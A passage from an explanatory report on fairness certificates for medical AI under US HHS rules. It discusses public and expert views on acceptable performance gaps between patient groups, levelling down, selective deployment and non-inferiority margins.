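Section 92.210 does not mention fairness certificates. HHS has set no maximum performance gap between subgroups, so a hospital could not prove compliance by showing that its model's gap is at most 8 percentage points. HHS also did not adopt a suggested safe harbor for hospitals that use a tool as its developer intended. A certificate could therefore serve only as evidence that the hospital made reasonable efforts.

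There is a good case for accepting a certificate as such. HHS asks whether a hospital has a process for evaluating its tools and what the developer told the hospital about possible discrimination. A certificate is more useful on both points than the vendors' assurances that Californian hospitals relied on, because it includes a number and the assumptions behind it. An investigator can check whether those assumptions hold at the hospital.

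A small clinic may also learn more from a certificate than from its own records. Suppose a clinic has 40 women and 40 men with confirmed disease, and its model detects about 80% of cases in each group. The measured TPR gap would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so a measured gap of zero would not rule out a true gap of 18 points. The sex predictor in the earlier comparison of methods gave a limit of about 13 points after allowing for sampling error. If the predictor's error rates hold for the clinic's patients, that limit is more informative than the clinic's own audit.

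The argument against accepting a certificate is that hospitals could use it as an excuse not to measure the gap between groups. A large hospital may have enough sick patients in each group to measure the gap precisely. US law has no general ban on recording race like the GDPR's, so the hospital could ask its patients. If a certificate were enough to satisfy HHS, the hospital would have little reason to ask, and a real gap could persist below the certified limit for years. Patients would be unlikely to complain, because HHS decided not to make hospitals tell patients which tools the hospitals use.

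Developers could also choose what to certify. A hospital that relied on the CheXpert limit for "any abnormality" would have almost no answer to a complaint that its model misses pneumonia in women, and none to a complaint about race.

A loose certificate, such as the calibration certificate for Black patients, leaves open whether the model is biased. An investigator might still argue that a hospital with such a certificate should have known about the risk and asked for better evidence. A cautious hospital might therefore avoid requesting certificates for small racial groups, which would leave the groups with the least evidence worse off.

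HHS could avoid much of this by weighing a certificate according to what else the hospital could have done. Under its existing factors, HHS already expects more of a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than of a small provider. A certificate that covers the right disease and groups would be good evidence of reasonable effort by a small clinic, but for a large hospital it should count mainly as a guide to which gaps to measure first.

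Either kind of hospital would need the figures the certificate is based on, such as the attribute predictor's error rates, to check that the certificate is still valid. After 28 December, no federal certification rule will require developers to disclose how they tested a tool for fairness. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 disclosures into their purchase contracts and to require them again whenever the developer updates the model. A hospital that wants to rely on a certificate could add the predictor's error rates to the same contract.

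## Asking patients, clinicians and the public how large a gap is acceptable

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US health rules set a maximum fairness gap, and one cannot be derived from mathematics. Bharti and colleagues certified that a chest X-ray model's true positive rate (TPR) differed by at most 6 percentage points between women and men. They leave the trade-offs to policy makers, domain experts and other stakeholders, and add that choosing a fairness measure also involves a moral assumption. For instance, someone who demands equalized odds implicitly treats everyone with the same true diagnosis as equally deserving of a correct result.

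### What a 6-point gap means for patients

Most patients could judge missed diagnoses more easily than a "6-point TPR gap". If 1,000 women and 1,000 men have the disease, a 6-point gap means the model misses 60 more people of one sex than of the other. How serious that is depends partly on how many people it misses overall.

| TPR for each sex | Missed per 1,000 sick patients, better-served sex | Missed per 1,000 sick patients, worse-served sex | Ratio |
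|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 92% | 20 | 80 | 4.0 |
| 80% and 74% | 200 | 260 | 1.3 |
| 50% and 44% | 500 | 560 | 1.1 |

A panel would treat these three models alike if it knew only the gap. If it knew only the ratio, it would call the top model the most unfair, although that model misses by far the fewest people of both sexes.

The panel would also need to know that 6 points is an upper limit on the gap. The real difference could be anywhere from zero to 60 patients, and the limit alone does not show which sex the model serves worse. The consequences of a gap depend on how the hospital uses the model. Many of the 60 may still get their diagnosis if a radiologist also reads every X-ray, but they may not if the model decides which X-rays a radiologist sees.

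### Surveys on fairness and accuracy

We know of no study in which patients or the public named the largest gap they would accept. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (December 2024) says it is "largely unknown" how the public would trade off goals such as fairness and accuracy.

Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, came closest to asking people for a number. They recruited 1,975 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and gave each 12 invented cases about lending, insurance or health care. In each case, an organisation had to choose between a more accurate algorithm that put women, people of colour or people with disabilities at a disadvantage of 5%, 10% or 20%, and one with more equal results that was 5, 10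 or 20 percentage points less accurate.

Participants chose the more equal algorithm in 53.5% of cases. Their support for it fell sharply when choosing it meant losing more accuracy, and rose when the other algorithm produced large differences between groups. Democrats tended to favour equality and Republicans accuracy.

A regulator could not convert these answers into a permitted gap, partly because the wording was ambiguous. In one sample case, an algorithm was 90% accurate and women were "20% more likely to be misclassified than men". With equal numbers of women and men, that could mean error rates of about 11% for women and 9% for men, or of 20% and 0%. Misclassification also combines missed cases with false alarms, which patients may regard very differently.

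Mourali and colleagues explain the trade-off between accuracy and equality with an invented bank. A single cut-off approves 83% of reliable borrowers in one group and 60% in the other, and 70% of all decisions are correct. Lowering the cut-off for everyone raises the 60% to 80% but reduces accuracy to 55%. Lowering it for the disadvantaged group alone reduces accuracy less, to 65%, but the bank must know who belongs to that group. A hospital without records of patients' protected attributes might likewise have to give up more accuracy for the same gain in equality.

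People's answers also depend on why they think a gap exists. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate hypothetical models for predicting cancer. In one question, a model trained only on patients of Race A was 88% accurate, and one trained only on patients of Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three ways of serving both groups: 88% accuracy for each, 83% for each, and 88% for one and 78% for the other.

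When participants did not know whether the two groups' figures differed, or knew they were equal, they favoured equal accuracy. When the figures differed, they often judged it fairer to preserve the difference. They found a gap more acceptable if one group's cancers seemed harder to predict, and less acceptable if the developer had collected too little data on that group. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn, so patients may think differently. But a panel would probably also want to know the cause of a gap, which a certificate does not show.

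People also don't agree on a single measure of fairness. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) estimated how much weight lay participants gave to three kinds of fairness in a tool related to surgeons' decisions. For race, the weights were 0.44 for similar predictions across groups when surgeons had made the same decision (which resembles equalized odds), 0.42 for predictions that correspond to the same decisions in every group (which resembles calibration), and 0.14 for similar predictions overall. A certificate for equalized odds would therefore cover less than half of what these participants valued.

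Professionals have not given a number either. *From Awareness to Action* (2026) surveyed about 70 public health researchers, of whom 84% would accept some loss of accuracy for fairness and 10% would accept none. The most common choice, at 62%, was a "small" loss. Yet 81% said they monitored fairness little or not at all in their own work.

Researchers could use a choice experiment to measure how large a gap people will accept. They could offer participants a model that misses 200 men and 260 women in every 1,000, and another that misses 235 of each, then vary the figures until people change their choice. Large surveys of this kind are feasible. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* used one to study how data quality, performance, governance and clinicians' oversight affected the choices of 3,000 Americans.

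The answers would still be hypothetical. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a choice experiment with Australian women, warns that stated preferences may differ from real ones because patients rarely get such a choice. Few of its participants knew that two readers already check each mammogram, so they may not have understood what the AI would replace.

### What juries and expert panels have recommended

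A citizens' jury gives a small, mixed group of people time and expert advice before they make recommendations. This suits a technical question better than a short survey does, but juries on medical AI have mostly discussed general principles.

*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (2024), by Carter, Aquino and colleagues, describes a jury of 30 Australians who spent 18 days considering when, if ever, health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. They watched presentations by four experts, questioned the experts online and met in Sydney for three days. A recommendation needed the support of at least 24 jurors.

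One of the jurors' 15 recommendations is close to a numerical rule. To gain approval, an AI system would have to perform "equal to or better than current standard health care practice". The jurors did not specify whether this should hold in every group or only on average. If only the average counts, a model that helps most patients but harms a small group could pass.

An Irish jury of 24 people met between September and December 2024 and made 25 recommendations, including a statutory regulator for AI in health care, equitable access and human oversight (Saintraint, 2025, *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*). Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, found similarly conditional support for AI among most of the 47 Australians in their discussion groups.

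*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two English juries, with 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry, that considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this made the systems less accurate. According to Carter and colleagues, jurors preferred accuracy only in the health scenarios. Lay people can evidently settle this kind of trade-off in five days, though they may disagree more about a gap between groups than about a missing explanation.

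The largest expert exercise was STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) used the Delphi method, in which participants vote and comment on proposals over several rounds. Of the 194 people who completed the first round, 71 completed the third. On average, 31% of participants were computer or data scientists and 16% were members of the public. A meeting of 26 people then settled the final text.

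Under its 29 recommendations, developers should identify groups at risk in advance, report the model's performance in each, and state the uncertainty. The recommendations don't set a maximum permitted gap, so developers, evaluators and auditors must judge whether a difference needs further investigation. Regulators and others told the project they found it hard to know where to set the threshold.

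One recommendation that helps when attributes are missing is for developers to check whether the limitations of their data differ for patients whose attribute is "unknown" or "prefer not to say".

None of these studies appears to have measured how many patients would state their race or sex for a bias test. This matters because a panel that chooses a tighter limit makes the hospital question more people. In the earlier audit example, lowering the certified limit from 8 points to 5 would require about six times as many sick patients. Alderman and colleagues also warn that some records can endanger people. In some countries, a person whose sexual orientation became known could face prison or execution. A panel might reasonably accept a looser limit in return for less data collection.

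### Equal rates or fewer missed cases

Suppose a panel has to choose between four models. Model A is already in use. The numbers are invented.

| | Missed per 1,000 sick men | Missed per 1,000 sick women | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 260 | 6 points |
| Model B | 260 | 260 | 0 points |
| Model C | 150 | 240 | 9 points |
| Model D | 230 | 230 | 0 points |

Model B closes the gap only by missing 60 more men, and no woman benefits. Philosophers call this levelling down. It is a risk in practice because some fairness methods, including the correction for the chest X-ray classifier, can narrow a gap this way.

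Model C has the widest gap but misses fewer men and fewer women than model A. A 6-point limit on the gap would forbid model C and permit model B, even though model B is worse for both sexes. A panel that set only a maximum gap could therefore harm the patients it wanted to protect.

A panel that cared only about the worst-off group would choose model D. Compared with model C, it spares 10 women a missed diagnosis but misses the diagnosis in 80 more men. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) applies the philosopher Derek Parfit's Priority View to medical AI. On this view, benefits to worse-off people count for more but do not always outweigh losses to others. Model D is then better than model C only if sparing a woman a missed diagnosis counts more than eight times as much as sparing a man one.

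A panel might find it more useful to debate that ratio than a maximum gap. As long as the panel gave some weight to missed diagnoses in men, it would never prefer model B to model A, however much more weight it gave to missed diagnoses in women.

There are still reasons to limit the gap itself. Patients may lose trust in a hospital that knowingly serves their group worse, and the gap may add to an older injustice. A limit can also push developers to collect better data on a group they have neglected. But these are reasons to demand improvement for that group, and model B does not provide any improvement for it.

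In *From Awareness to Action*, the public health researchers' highest priority was that an algorithm's recommendations should not be worse for any income group. Equal recommendations across groups came second. This ranking is only tentative evidence of a preference for model C, because "not worse" could mean not worse than current care or not worse than for other groups, which is close to equality.

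### Withholding a model from the group it serves badly

A developer whose model works badly for one group can delay it for everyone, release it for everyone, or release it only for the groups it serves well. Vandersluis and Savulescu defend the last option, selective deployment, in some circumstances.

One of Vandersluis and Savulescu's examples is a University of Cambridge model that predicts how breast cancer patients will fare with different treatments. Its developers used data from almost a million women and offered it only for women, so men kept the care they already had. There was too little data on men because about one man develops breast cancer for every 100 women. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that waiting for more data would have denied women an urgent benefit without helping men, while including men might have led to harmful advice.

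Vandersluis and Savulescu find melanoma, a skin cancer, a harder case. Data on dark skin are scarce partly because melanoma is about 30 times more common in light-skinned patients than in dark-skinned ones, but past injustice may also contribute. Google's DermAssist app, which covered melanoma among other skin conditions, used a model whose 16,530 training samples included only 46 with the darkest skin type. Public information does not show whether the app harmed dark-skinned patients. If such an app helped these patients overall despite more false alarms, Vandersluis and Savulescu would release it for everyone, with separate accuracy figures for each group. If it did them more harm than good, they see a strong argument for offering it only to light-skinned patients while developers urgently gathered more data.

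Critics may object that a group already worse off should not have to wait while others benefit. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that the same principle would deny women the Cambridge model until it worked for men. They accept that historic injustice strengthens a group's claim, but would address it through easier access to doctors, openness about the model's limits and a firm commitment to collect data.

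They also concede that companies could exploit the policy by building a cheap product for the majority and vaguely promising to include everyone else later. Regulators would therefore have to check that the exclusion had a good scientific reason and that the developer carried out its plan to end it. Even so, the argument works better for rare conditions than for common ones such as diabetes, where a developer has ample opportunity to collect the missing data.

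Selective deployment is especially difficult when patients' attributes are unknown. The hospital must know which group the model serves worse, and a certificate may not show this, as in the worked chest X-ray example.

The hospital must also know each patient's group. On the Stanford X-rays, the model that predicted whether a patient was Black was wrong for 3.9% of images, and 7.2% of images were of Black patients. If all the errors were on images of Black patients, a hospital that used these predictions to withhold a diagnostic model from Black patients would still use it on more than half of the images it meant to exclude. Asking every patient would be more accurate, but the hospital would need a rule for those who declined to answer.

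Software that detects unfamiliar images could in theory replace group labels, though Vandersluis and Savulescu note that researchers have questioned its reliability. If a hospital has no workable way to exclude a group, Vandersluis and Savulescu favour delaying use of the model until it works reasonably well for that group.

### Borrowing a margin from drug trials

Drug researchers often have to decide how much worse a new treatment can be than an existing one and still be acceptable. If an effective drug already exists, giving trial patients a placebo may be unethical. Researchers can instead test whether a new drug is worse than the existing one by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin.

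Researchers usually take two steps to justify a non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse a new drug may be than the existing one. Suppose past trials found that the existing drug cures 20 percentage points more patients than a placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 28 points. Researchers take the cautious figure of 12, because a new drug that was 12 points worse than the existing one might be no better than a placebo. They then decide how much of this 12-point benefit the new drug must preserve. If they choose half, the margin is 6 points, and the new drug passes if the whole confidence interval for its shortfall lies below 6 points.

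The cautious figure comes from data, but what share of it to preserve is a judgement. Patients may accept a slightly less effective drug because it has fewer side effects or is easier to take.

The statistical part of this method suits fairness gaps well, and the FDA's draft oximeter test already works in a similar way. The justification is harder to transfer, because in a drug trial the patients who risk a less effective treatment also get its advantages. With a fairness gap, women may have more missed diagnoses while men get most of the benefit.

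A gap also has no natural baseline like the placebo in a drug trial. Suppose doctors using a model detect 80% of pneumonia cases in men and 74% in women, a gap of 6 points. With the same gap, the model could be helping both sexes, if doctors detected 70% of cases in each without it, or harming women, if they detected 78% in each.

A closer equivalent would compare the model with current care separately in each group. The Australian jury's rule would then set the margin at zero. A model exactly as good as current care would pass only about one time in 40 in any one group, because the whole confidence interval would have to exclude any shortfall. Developers would therefore have to show that their model was better than current care, or the panel would have to tolerate a small loss.

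An overall comparison is not enough to show that a model works well for every group of patients. Vandersluis and Savulescu report that Google's skin disease model was "noninferior to dermatologists", but only one of its 4,146 validation samples came from a patient with the darkest skin type. The result therefore could not show whether the model matched dermatologists for such patients.

Small permitted losses can add up. If each of three updates may be 6 points worse than the version before it, the last could be 18 points worse than the original. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every version with the same standard of care.

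### Objections to asking a panel

Even a carefully chosen panel may not represent the patients a gap affects. The organisers of the Australian jury invited 6,000 households and received 109 eligible replies (1.8%). Carter and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been unusually civic-minded, but argue that random invitations gave households an equal chance to take part and that the final selection produced a jury similar to the population.

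Matching a jury to the population gives small groups little protection. The jury had one Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander member, which matched their 3.2% share of the population but left one person to speak for all of them. Organisers of a panel on fairness could give extra seats to the groups most likely to have diagnoses missed, though others might then accuse the organisers of choosing the outcome.

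A majority could also accept a gap at a minority's expense. The Irish jury required 80% support, so a recommendation could pass with four of its 24 members opposed. It also counted "live with it" as support, so one could pass even if no member liked it. Given the political divide in Mourali and colleagues' survey, a panel might instead never reach 80% agreement on how large a gap is acceptable.

Publishing dissent helps with both problems. Carter and colleagues report that one juror opposed a requirement for diverse training data because specialised data might suit some minorities better. The Irish process included a minority report, according to iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025). A panel on acceptable gaps could likewise publish the range of limits its members favoured. A panel's vote could not excuse a gap that is illegal under discrimination law.

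The people who brief a panel can influence its answer. A gap of "six points" sounds smaller than "60 missed diagnoses". Carter and colleagues also accept that their jurors might have reached different views with different case studies. Organisers can reduce this influence by presenting the same gap in several ways and letting critics of the model review the material.

Finally, a company or government may consult people after it has made a decision, to make that decision look democratic. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an editorial about the Australian jury, argues that the jury's value depends on timely action and continuing public involvement. The Irish jurors' open letter reached ministers on 21 February 2025, and Saintraint lists the government's response as pending that month.

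Independent scrutiny makes such misuse harder. The Irish jury had an outside oversight panel, and *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* proposes a framework for judging how well organisers run a jury. Its developers tested it on the Australian jury, which they had run themselves, so an outside assessment would be more convincing. A regulator could also promise in advance either to adopt the jury's limit or to publish its reasons for rejecting it.

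If a panel doesn't decide how large a gap is acceptable, someone else has to. FDA staff based the proposed oximeter limits largely on what good devices could achieve, and the EU's draft standard on risk management lets developers set their own criteria. A panel that publishes its votes and reasons at least gives patients who disagree something specific to challenge.
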